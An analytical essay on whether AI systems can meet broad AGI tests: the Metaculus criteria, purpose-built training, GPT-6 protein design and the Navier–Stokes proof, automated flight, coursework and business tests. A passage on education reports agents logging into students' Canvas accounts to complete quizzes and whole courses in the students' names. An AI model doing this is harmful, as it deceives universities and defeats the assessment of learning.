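A successful performance doesn't reveal which of the four arrangements produced it. Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist who has written a book on general AI, makes this the central point of *Some Things to Know about Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). A system can pass a test by a method that works for many problems or by one that works only for that test. Inferring the general method from a pass is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it.

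Roitblat also says that current models carry an "anthropogenic debt", meaning that people do most of the work of solving the problem before the model starts. They turn a vague need into a well-structured problem, choose the architecture and gather the data. The machine then has the comparatively simple job of adjusting numbers to reduce the errors.

Success at a task doesn't prove that a system used a general method, but it is still evidence of one. Several very different successes together are good evidence, just as wet streets all over town are good evidence of rain. An examiner can also find out how a system solved a task without relying on the result alone, by reading the harness, asking what the developers trained on, or changing the task in a way nobody prepared for and seeing what happens.

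The claim about debt is harder to assess, because it was largely true of Watson and is less true now. A person who asks a current model to find out why a shop is losing money has done little to structure the problem. But people often choose the problems on which laboratories demonstrate their models, and that choice is part of the work of structuring them.

### How Metaculus tries to exclude a bundle

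On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when AGI will arrive, so the questions need rules that would stop someone from winning with a box of specialists. There are two main questions. The weaker one dates from January 2020, and Our World in Data (2023) reproduces its opening. It asks for "a single unified software system" that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

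- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms.

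The stronger question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for its own prediction market, sets tasks that need only be achievable by some humans. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and uses judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also use suitable robotic equipment to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

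Both questions define "unified" in almost the same words. The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game or builds the car. The stated purpose is to rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not to test introspection.

The rule is clever because it turns a question about design into something a judge can observe. If a system is four specialist programs joined by a switch, the program that talks has no access to the one that plays, so it can't report how the game is going. But a builder could get around the rule by having the game-playing program write a log and a language model read it aloud. The rule also tests whether the parts share information, not who adapted them, so one network that engineers had trained separately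 on each task, as with Gato, would satisfy it.

The weaker question also limits task-specific preparation. The system must have fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data, and it must explore Montezuma's Revenge within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. These limits make the question partly a test of learning. The stronger question has harder tasks but no such limits, so in this respect it guards less against purpose-built solutions. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry, that a rigid model which can't develop new capabilities for itself might still qualify. Traders put the chance that the Metaculus question would prove too weak at 76%, but there were very few of them and they were betting play money.

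Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the stronger question, had a forecast of 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, with about 1,900 people taking part. The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median forecast of 7 February 2027 in mid-2025, with even odds that the date would fall between November 2025 and December 2029. The best models now have little trouble with exam questions and short programming problems, so the stronger forecast probably depends mainly on the requirements involving the model car and the hostile judges.

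### Training one skill at a time

The most influential recent version of the complaint came from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. His December 2025 essay, *Thoughts on AI progress*, described a supply chain of companies that build training environments for the laboratories. One environment teaches a model to use a web browser, another to build financial models in a spreadsheet. Patel argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He noted that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use before they start work.

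Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this answer missed what makes a human worker valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job consists of hundreds of such small judgements, so nobody can afford a training run for every one.

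If the slides take a technician two hours a week at $40 an hour, they cost about $4,200 a year. A custom training pipeline for $20,000 would take almost five years to pay for itself, and the laboratory might change its staining method before then. The same $20,000 spent on training for spreadsheets would come to two cents per person if a million people used them. Purpose-built training is therefore practical for skills that many people share, but impractical for those specific to one workplace or household, which are largely what running a business or raising a family requires.

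In the same essay, Patel dismissed the popular idea that laboratories would train an AI researcher skill by skill, and that it would then discover how to make machines learn as people do. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers had failed to solve for so long.

Eleven months later, Patel (2026) had largely accepted the idea. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He stresses that they did so while showing little sign that they could ask deep questions or invent new fields. He thinks the same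 limited talent is even more useful in AI research, because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change improves training, and it can measure that.

Patel (2026) has changed his forecast more than his view of current systems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence", complains that it can't be his video editor, and says that current models are worse than people at almost everything. But he now thinks a system with purpose-built skills can produce a general one, provided that AI research is among those skills. People who criticize today's systems as narrow can therefore agree with his forecast for 2030.

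One part of his case for the diagnosis is out of date. He lists quick mastery of unfamiliar video games as a key difference between people and current AI, but Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 games, at least with the harness that preserved its reasoning. That harness contained no hints about the games, so it was not purpose-built in the relevant sense.

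Patel also reports two findings that count against the complaint. He paid for a study, carried out with a Princeton student, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, and those methods aren't specific to any task. But the study leaves out the later stage of training, which uses the purpose-built environments.

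The other finding makes it harder to say who the engineers are. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude designs an environment in which the next Claude learns to use a spreadsheet, an earlier model has done some of the adapting, rather than people or the model being tested. One answer is to count the laboratory's models together as a single system that improves itself, but that would be generous and hard to reconcile with the single-system condition.

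### Proteins designed by a general model

Until recently, protein design was a good example of work that only specialized systems could do. Goldfeder and colleagues cited AlphaFold, a protein program, to argue that engineers should build specialized systems instead of general ones. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code, and that some of the designs worked in the laboratory.

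凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the preprint, describes a first experiment in which GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how its design and the receptor might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and building blocks that would support those interactions. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for the shapes and selected the candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target.

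RFdiffusion, a program built for this kind of design, achieved 19% in its original paper. Luck would shift a result from 322 designs by only three or four percentage points, so it doesn't explain the gap, although the two figures come from different experiments. In a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2's shapes scored slightly behind RFdiffusion's. A newer internal OpenAI model scored well ahead, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the standard against 27.8%.

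The task in a second experiment was to rewrite the sequences of existing antibodies and similar molecules. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 (70%) attached to their targets. So did 179 (66%) of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies. These rates are much higher, presumably because the starting molecules already worked.

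The shapes are strong evidence against the complaint, since a general model did something for which scientists had needed a dedicated program. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the models appear to draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology together, as one would hope from general knowledge. The laboratory result of the first experiment is less clear evidence, because the 10.9% came from GPT-6.2 and the specialised models together. If OpenAI's researchers arranged for the specialised models to do their part, this was one model with a harness for the task. If GPT-6.2 had decided for itself that it needed them and found them, it would have been a system that calls specialists, which would have been more impressive than working alone.

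To separate the contributions, researchers could put RFdiffusion's shapes and GPT-6.2's shapes through the same later steps, for the same targets, and compare the hit rates. They would also need to know whether OpenAI had trained its models on protein-design exercises. If it had, the ability might be another product of training one skill at a time.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows how easily one system can get credit for another's work. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they can, because a smooth force can make a fluid that starts at rest develop a vortex that stretches and shrinks, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

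OpenAI's internal model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The internal model was still in training, and the researchers switched the agents to a newer version of it partway through. Around 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that succeeded.

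Human researchers steered the effort. They chose the problems, and told some groups of agents to look for a proof that the equations never break down and others to look for a breakdown. When about a hundred agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents from other problems to it and gave them the new result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

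Hardly any of this was purpose-built. The researchers supplied the question and the organisation, but the agents produced the mathematics, and the researchers ran the same procedure on all the open Millennium Prize problems. So the episode counts against the complaint, at least for mathematics. It also supports part of Roitblat's argument, because people picked a problem that was already precisely stated and decided where to concentrate.

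But an achievement counts toward the four-task test only if the same system could also attempt the other tasks, and "OpenAI's AI" is not such a system. Even a careful observer like Patel, while calling GPT-6 narrow, says it can solve Millennium Prize problems, crediting it with the internal model's work.

The proof is secure, and Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in it. In September, the *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, described the problem as having "apparently been settled". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, announced no award. Its rules cover how to assign credit as well as how to judge correctness. The institute also wants people to understand the proof, not just check it, and regards its own slowness as a virtue. OpenAI has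 said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### People use autopilots too

The obvious reply to the complaint is that people also rely on specialists and specialized tools, so nobody would pass the four-task test if such help disqualified a candidate. An airline pilot uses an autopilot for most of a flight, a business owner hires an accountant, and a parent takes a sick child to a doctor. Adams and colleagues make a related point by citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that every child inherits tools from its culture, such as books and calculators, and that these tools affect how fast and how far the child develops.

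A system with specialised parts can still be general, but this doesn't answer the objection that today's systems rely on their engineers to adapt them to new problems. A business owner who notices that her accounts are a mess can decide that an accountant would help, choose one, and look for another if the first makes mistakes. A machine that did the same would deserve the same credit for adapting, but not if its engineers had foreseen the messy accounts and connected it to accounting software.

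One way to tell whether a system has a general ability or depends on tools its engineers built is to take a tool away. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects flies by hand. A business owner whose accountant resigns usually can't do the tax return herself, but she can find someone who can. If an examiner deletes the ledger from the software an AI system uses to run a shop, a system with the general ability will build another or at least notice that it has lost track of the money, while one that depended on its engineers may keep ordering stock without noticing.

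A better reply is that human training is purpose-built too. A flying school teaches from a prepared syllabus, and airline pilots have to train separately, mostly in a simulator, for each type of large aircraft they fly. A university course is a sequence of exercises designed to build one skill after another. Patel is right that office workers don't rehearse every program in advance, but pilots do something similar with aircraft. The difference between human training and a model's is therefore one of degree. An instructor can teach a new pilot in dozens of hours, mostly by talking and demonstrating, and the same lessons work for nearly everyone. If engineers could prepare a model for a new job with a week of ordinary instruction, hardly anyone would call the result purpose-built.

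Brains have specialised parts too. Some regions respond mainly to faces, and others to movement. In people who can read, a patch in much the same place from person to person responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a region for it, so this patch becomes specialised when a person learns to read. Specialised parts in a machine therefore don't show that it is a bundle of separate sub-systems, because a single system can develop such parts by learning.

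Other parts of the brain owe more to natural selection, which prepared people to see, walk and recognise faces before they had any practice. Although nobody designed these abilities, individuals didn't work them out for themselves, so a consistent critic should give people no more credit for them than a machine gets for what its engineers built in. This matters much more for raising a child than for flying, studying or running a company, which our distant ancestors never did. Evolution did a great deal to prepare parents, who find a baby's cry hard to ignore and its face hard to dislike.

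## Can AI fly an aircraft and earn a degree?

Pilots and students, by contrast, learn from instructors, and official examiners decide when they have learned enough. Anyone testing a machine at flying or studying can therefore use an existing standard.

### What the examiners require

The usual American licence for flying light aircraft is the private pilot certificate. An applicant has to pass a written test, log enough flying hours, and then pass a flight test with an examiner. The written test has 60 questions with three possible answers each, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 70%, according to *Free Private Pilot Practice Test 2026* by RotatePilot, a company that sells test preparation. The FAA's *CY2025 AKT Volume Report* records that applicants took the aeroplane version 44,657 times in 2025. They passed 89.56% of the time, with an average score of 81.64%.

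The required flight hours take much longer. For a single-engine aeroplane, the US rule, eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience*, normally requires at least 40, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. The applicant must make ten landings at night, train for three hours by instruments only, and complete a solo trip of 150 nautical miles with landings at three places. Normally only 2.5 of the 40 hours can come from a simulator, or 5 at some approved schools, so a system with a million simulated hours would still have to fly almost all of the required hours in a real aircraft. In the practical test, the examiner questions the applicant and then asks for manoeuvres such as stalls, landings and a simulated engine failure.

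A degree has no single final test like this. A typical American bachelor's degree takes about forty courses, each with its own assignments, examinations and attendance requirements. Many subjects add laboratory work, a long project or a placement with an employer. A history student may never enter a laboratory, while a nursing student has to look after real patients under supervision. Earning a degree is therefore much easier for software in some subjects than in others, and the four-task test doesn't specify a subject.

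### Aircraft that fly themselves

An autopilot works by feedback. It compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, moves a control to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times a second. A simple rule for holding the nose at the right angle is

$$\delta = K_p(\theta^* - \theta) - K_d\,\dot\theta .$$

Here $\delta$ is how far the autopilot moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. $\theta$ is the nose's current angle, $\theta^*$ is the target, and $\dot\theta$ is how fast the nose is rising. Suppose $K_p$ is 0.5 and $K_d$ is 0.3. If the nose is 4 degrees too low but already rising at 2 degrees a second, the autopilot moves the elevator by $0.5 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 2 = 1.4$ degrees. The correction shrinks as the nose approaches its target. Engineers choose the two constants to suit the aircraft, and the same values could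 make another type swing up and down. This solution is highly purpose-built, and it works extremely well.

Autopilots could manage nearly a whole flight half a century ago. In May 1972, two test pilots took a Lockheed TriStar airliner from California to Washington with 115 people on board and the automatic system engaged from the take-off roll to the landing, according to Lockheed Martin's account, quoted in the forum thread *Single-pilot airliners and AI*. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *World's first commercial airplane gets OK for auto takeoff* that regulators first certified automatic take-off for a commercial aircraft, the Embraer E195-E2, around the start of December 2026. The pilot still pushes the throttle and keeps the aircraft straight on the runway, while the software controls pitch and bank as the nose lifts and during the first part of the climb. This certification came more than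 54 years after the TriStar flight, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence that a machine can't do something.

Garmin's Autoland, which lands a light aircraft in an emergency, made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and the system switched itself on. The two pilots were conscious but chose to monitor it rather than take back control because the flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. The pilot had also lost contact with air traffic control, according to the FAA statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, notes that the aircraft was fit to fly on to Oklahoma City the next day. This was a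 less demanding test than one with an unconscious pilot, because the pilots could have intervened at any point, though the system did the same work.

In May 2024 the US Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, while AI flew it and neither he nor the test pilot behind him touched the controls. A commentary in Flying that describes the trip expresses doubt that AI could match human ingenuity in an unprecedented emergency. One example it gives is United 232, an airliner that lost all its hydraulic controls in 1989. The crew steered it to a runway by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and most of the people on board survived the crash landing. Designers can't prepare a system for a failure they haven't imagined, so such an emergency would distinguish general competence from purpose-built competence better than any ordinary flight. But handling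 one is far beyond what a private pilot has to demonstrate, and most human pilots never face one.

The broadest demonstration so far came in September 2026, when a single-engine Cessna Caravan crossed the United States from California in a week. The aviation company Joby had converted it to fly itself. Paul (2026), in *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight*, reports that it covered 3,199 miles in several stages. The system taxied, took off, cruised and landed, flew through the busy airspace over Phoenix, and changed course around thunderstorms. A safety pilot was on board but never had to help.

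The Caravan's flight was far longer than any flight required for a private licence, but it would not have counted as solo time because a safety pilot was aboard. Anyone who still denies that a machine has flown an aircraft has to rely on details like this. The stronger objection is that neither Joby's system nor Autoland was designed for the other three tasks.

### A robot in the pilot's seat

Some engineers use a robot to work an aircraft's existing controls instead of modifying the aircraft. In a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the company Aurora Flight Sciences used cameras to read the cockpit instruments and a robotic arm to work the controls. The World Economic Forum's *A ‘robot pilot’ has landed a Boeing 737 in a simulator* (2017) reports that the system had also been tried in a Cessna. DARPA wanted a system that operators could move cheaply between types of aircraft,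 because upgrading an aircraft's own electronics and software can cost tens of millions of dollars.

PIBOT, a humanoid robot from the South Korean university KAIST, is meant to learn procedures from flight manuals, follow voice communications and use a cockpit built for people. KAIST's *Humanoid Robot Pilot PIBOT Wins Best Paper Award*, from June 2026, shows it flying a simulator and working the instruments and control stick while seated in a real KLA-100 light aircraft, but mentions no real flight. In earlier tests covered by New Atlas, PIBOT had taxied, taken off, cruised and landed only in a simulator.

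PIBOT can also steer a ship. KAIST's engineers combined it with a language model so that it could act on spoken orders, and it held the headings it was given, according to KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim's Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering*. No autopilot can operate two such different vehicles. PIBOT's human-shaped body explains part of this breadth, since people designed both sets of controls for human hands. Whether the rest counts as learning depends on how much the robot worked out from manuals and how much the engineers prepared.

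### What language models know about flying

Written aviation questions are now fairly easy for language models. In February 2025 Philip Greenspun, a flight instructor, took a refresher quiz and then gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which matched every correct answer (Greenspun, 2025, *ChatGPT renews its Flight Instructor certificate*). *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 1,200 questions drawn from flight manuals and regulations. The models scored between 74% and 89%, all above the FAA's pass mark of 70%, and the best scored higher than the average human applicant does on the FAA's exam. The benchmark is a different exam, though, with four options per question instead of the FAA's three.

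Yuan and colleagues tested whether models could use such knowledge. They built a simulated cockpit for two light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper, and wrote 73 emergency tasks based on the manufacturers' handbooks. The model could read instruments and set switches. An attempt succeeded only if every control and system ended in the right state and the model never broke a safety rule. Breaking one failed the attempt even if the model later corrected the mistake.

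The model had the job of the pilot who monitors the systems while a colleague controls the flight path, so it did not fly the aircraft itself. It was also under less time pressure than a pilot in a real cockpit, because the simulated systems changed only when the model acted.

Of the twelve models in this part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts on 53.4% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, that figure would have been about 38% ($0.726^3$), so it was dependable on some emergencies and weak on others. It handled an engine fire in all six attempts in the Cessna, but in only one of twelve in the Piper.

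In two-thirds of the failed attempts across all the models, the model made a rather human mistake. It dealt with the main danger but missed another step, often one it had completed in another attempt at the same task. Other failures were more worrying. During an electrical fire, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that the standby battery should probably stay armed, as in normal operation, so it skipped the step of switching the battery off, and the fire warning stayed lit. The model decided that the light might just need resetting, opened the vents, turned the power back on and finished the task with the simulated fire still burning. Nine of the twelve models failed every attempt at this emergency.

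Some mistakes came from applying sensible general knowledge to an aircraft it didn't fit. When a Piper engine is on fire, the handbook requires the pilot to open the cowl flap, a vent that lets air flow past the engine. Yuan and colleagues studied the reasoning of four models, and three of them closed the flap to starve the fire of oxygen. A person might well guess the same, which is why pilots train on a particular aircraft and keep its checklist within reach. The models had no checklist and would presumably have done better with one. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might also do better without one.

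Knowing the material did not guarantee that a model could handle an emergency. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B answered about as many written questions correctly as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but succeeded in only 18.7% of its emergency attempts, compared with 46.1% for DeepSeek. This is a good reason for the licence to require both a written and a practical test.

### Language models at the controls

Language models also have difficulty flying by hand because they take time to answer. A light aircraft gliding at 65 knots travels about 33 metres a second. If the model takes five seconds to choose a correction, the aircraft will have moved 167 metres and the correction will be out of date. An autopilot using the rule above would have made dozens of small adjustments in that time.

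Accuracy matters too. *Hand by Hand* (2025) tested GPT-4o as an instructor that reads flight data and tells a human learner what to do next. Its instructions for landing without engine power were right 92.6% of the time, so about one in fourteen was wrong, in a manoeuvre that allows only one attempt. *PilotBench* (2026) used real flight data to test how well models predict an aircraft's path and attitude. Yuan and colleagues cite its finding that predictions got worse when the flight was changing quickly, which is when a pilot needs them most.

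The obvious solution is for the language model to make the slow decisions and leave the fast corrections to ordinary software. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), researchers had models from five companies fly a small real drone. Each model had to take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land, while an autopilot handled the continuous control. All five succeeded with each of two kinds of autopilot, but the ten successes took twenty attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a sixth model, succeeded on its fifth try. The drone's position estimate could be wrong by about a metre, so the results show that it moved in the right direction, but not that it moved exactly one metre.

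A model could also write the fast software itself. *What if We Let AI Take the Controls?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude flew in a flight simulator by repeatedly revising its own code. If Claude started with only access to the simulator and a request to fly, this is the most interesting of these trials, because a general system built its own specialized software, as engineers do for an ordinary autopilot. But a simulator lets the pilot crash and try again, which is very useful for writing code by trial and error and isn't possible in a real aircraft.

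Live trials with people have so far used language models more cautiously. Hickman (2026), *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, describes an adviser for emergencies that researchers tested in a simulator and with test pilots on a Learjet. The adviser finds relevant information quickly, somewhat like an advanced search function, and the pilots do the flying.

No model is known to have both passed the FAA's written test and flown a full-size aircraft. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closer than one might expect, having scored above 70% on Yuan and colleagues' aviation questions, handled nearly half of the simulated emergencies, and flown a drone one metre with an autopilot's help. If the model alone counts as the system, one system did all three. That is still far short of a solo trip of 150 nautical miles. Connecting a language model to something like Joby's system might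 close much of the gap, but the purpose-built part would then do most of the flying.

### From single questions to whole courses

Studying suits a language model much better than flying, since most of the work is text and a delay in answering isn't dangerous. For the 2024 paper *Could ChatGPT Get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, tested GPT-4 on questions from 50 courses. It answered 65.8% correctly on average. For 85.1% of the questions, at least one of several ways of prompting produced the right answer. The second figure overstates the model's ability, because a student who didn't know the subject couldn't tell which answer to hand in.

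A year later, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, had ChatGPT do the work for a full one-semester course at the University of Illinois in control systems, the branch of engineering behind autopilots. The course had 115 pieces of assessed work, from multiple-choice questions to programming and long written analysis. The researchers acted like students making the least possible effort. ChatGPT finished with about 82%, a B, slightly below the class average of 85%. It did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects.

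People still had to give ChatGPT each of those 115 pieces of work. Agents, which can operate a web browser, don't need much of that help. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents can use a student's password to log in to Canvas, the software many colleges use to run their courses. They find the materials, complete quizzes and join discussions, and their work mostly looks like a person's. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, the educator Mills tried one agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, in a test account, and it started on the quizzes immediately.

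In early 2026, entrepreneur Advait Paliwal launched an agent called Einstein to connect to Canvas on a student's behalf. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes an Inside Higher Ed report that agents can now complete entire online courses. In MathWorks' *Hey AI, add computation to my modern physics course, thanks*, a physics instructor says that a student can log in and ask an agent to do every assignment in every course, and that the instructor can ask another agent to mark them all. The instructor has demonstrated that agents can do both, so in principle a course could run without anyone learning anything.

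None of this evidence includes a set of marks, and the Illinois trial provided marks for only one course. The broadest recent judgement comes from an MIT committee, which reported in August 2026 that AI can complete "almost" all the written assignments set for the university's undergraduates (Spitalniak, 2026). MIT's assignments are hard, and models have improved greatly since ChatGPT earned its B, so the best current systems can probably complete the written part of a degree in most subjects.

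### What stands between coursework and a degree

No AI is known to have completed a whole degree, partly for a reason unrelated to ability. An agent that uses a student's account does the work in the student's name, so if nobody notices, the university gives the degree to the student. A machine could meet the achievement reading only if a university enrolled it openly, as in Ben Goertzel's robot student test.

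Other requirements are obstacles for software. A chemistry student has to measure liquids and notice when a reaction goes wrong, and a trainee teacher has to hold the attention of a class. A robot might eventually do the lab work, and a language model can already plan the experiment and analyse the results, but neither is the same as completing the laboratory course. Group projects are a smaller obstacle. An agent could do its share of a report by email if the other students agreed to work with it.

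The oral defence of a project is less clearly out of reach. Current models can hold a spoken conversation and explain technical work in detail. To answer well for an hour, a model would also need a good record of what it did months earlier and why. Nobody seems to have tried this with a real degree committee, and an examiner who knew the candidate was a machine might ask different questions.

Universities are now giving more marks for work that AI can't easily do for a student. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory course in artificial intelligence at the University of Washington Bothell. Models could do most of its assignments, so Pisan abolished examinations and based the marks on exercises in class, reflective writing and a team project that students have to defend. The course had no policy on AI in 2023, but by 2026 it required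 students to use AI. Changes like these make it harder for an agent to earn a degree in secret, but they are weaker evidence about what AI can do, because classroom exercises exclude software mainly by requiring someone to be in the room.

### Passing without learning

Final marks are poor evidence of learning in a language model that has already read the textbooks. Physics teachers sometimes measure how much a class has learned by testing it before and after the course and calculating the normalised gain,

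$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100 - \text{before}},$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved. A student who goes from 20% to 80% has a gain of 60/80, or 0.75. A model that goes from 90% to 92% gets the better mark, but its gain is only 2/10, or 0.2. If it had scored 100% at the start, the formula would have no value at all, because there would have been nothing left to learn.

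On the readiness reading, this doesn't disqualify the degree. Universities give French degrees to students who grew up speaking French, and a model deserves the same treatment. On the learning reading, however, passing a standard course proves almost nothing about a model that already knew the material.

A better test would teach something that did not exist when the model was trained, such as an invented language or a newly written code of law. Examiners could also do something impossible with people and give the final exam to two copies of the same model, one that had taken the course and one that hadn't. The difference in their marks would show how much the model had learned from the course. If the course lasted a full term and later lessons depended on earlier ones, the test would also show whether the model could build on what it had learned.

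Flying has less of this problem, because nobody learns to land in a crosswind by reading about it. The 40-hour rule also gives a rough human standard for speed of learning. So far, the machines that fly full-size aircraft best are systems that engineers designed for flying, while the general models that do best at academic work have barely flown. The table compares the main trials with the three readings.

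| System | Built for | Human set-up | Result | Reading it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland | Emergency landings | Two pilots watched | One safe landing in a real emergency | Achievement and readiness, for emergency landings only |
| X-62A | Flying a test fighter | Test pilot aboard | Flew without anyone touching the controls | Achievement, for one test flight |
| Joby's Caravan | Flying one type of aircraft | Safety pilot aboard, never needed | Crossed the United States | Achievement, and probably readiness for that aircraft |
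| PIBOT | Using vehicles designed for people | Engineers prepared the robot | Flew a simulator and worked a real aircraft's controls | Readiness in a simulator only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | Another pilot controlled the flight path | 72.6% success in simulated emergencies | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General use | An autopilot controlled the drone | One short drone flight, on the fifth attempt | None |
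| Claude | General use | Access to a flight simulator | Flew by revising its own code | Some evidence for learning, in a simulator |
| ChatGPT | General use | People supplied 115 pieces of coursework | A grade of B in one course | Achievement, for one course |
| Einstein | Completing online courses | A student's Canvas account | Launched commercially, without published marks | Readiness for online courses, if it works as advertised |

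## Can AI run a business and raise a child?

Most people can open a shop or have a child without an examiner checking that they know how. The results take months or years to appear for a business and about two decades for a child. The lack of a test and the long wait make it much harder to find out whether a machine can run a business or raise a child.

A business can fail through bad luck, so a single failure is weak evidence that an AI is incompetent. About half of new American businesses close within five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and many of their owners must have been competent. Suppose half of the shops run by competent owners last five years, but only one in five of those run by incompetent owners. If an AI runs one shop, it is only 1.6 times as likely to close if the AI is incompetent (80% against 50%). Ten shops would provide stronger evidence. Two or fewer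 would survive 68% of the time if the AI is incompetent, but only 5% of the time if it is competent. That test would require ten leases and take five years, however, and by then hardly anyone would still be using the model.

People also disagree about what counts as success. An owner who closes early and keeps her savings may have shown better judgement than one who borrows to stay open. One couple may be proud that their daughter took over the family farm, while another may be proud that their daughter left to do something else.

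### Turning $100,000 into a million

A test of running a business can at least have a clear pass mark, such as an amount of money to make. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed one in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). An AI would get $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

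Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away. More than three years later, no AI has publicly done it. He was testing for what he called "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI, and wanted to know what an AI can get done rather than whether it is intelligent as such.

Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail the test, and that a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass it if the investment had long enough to grow. The second objection overlooks the test's time limit, since money growing at 7% a year takes 34 years to increase tenfold. But Agarwal (2026) reports in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* that when Suleyman restated the test in January 2026, he asked only whether an agent could legally turn $100,000 into $1 million. Casinos are legal in many places, and in a fair game, a mindless program that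 kept betting until it had either $1 million or nothing would succeed one time in ten, because its average gain has to be zero.

Requiring a retail business makes this harder, though an owner who spends everything on advertising one novelty product is also placing a bet. Also, if one AI found an easy way to make a million dollars, others would copy it and the profit would shrink, so a later system could be just as capable and still fail.

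Lex Fridman's billion-dollar standard for AGI, which Jensen Huang said AI had already met, depends even more on luck. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang qualifies the claim: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." His example is an agent that makes a simple app, which a few billion people buy for 50 cents before the business folds. He says he couldn't have predicted which early websites would take off either. If millions of agents release apps, one may become a hit even if none of them has much business sense.

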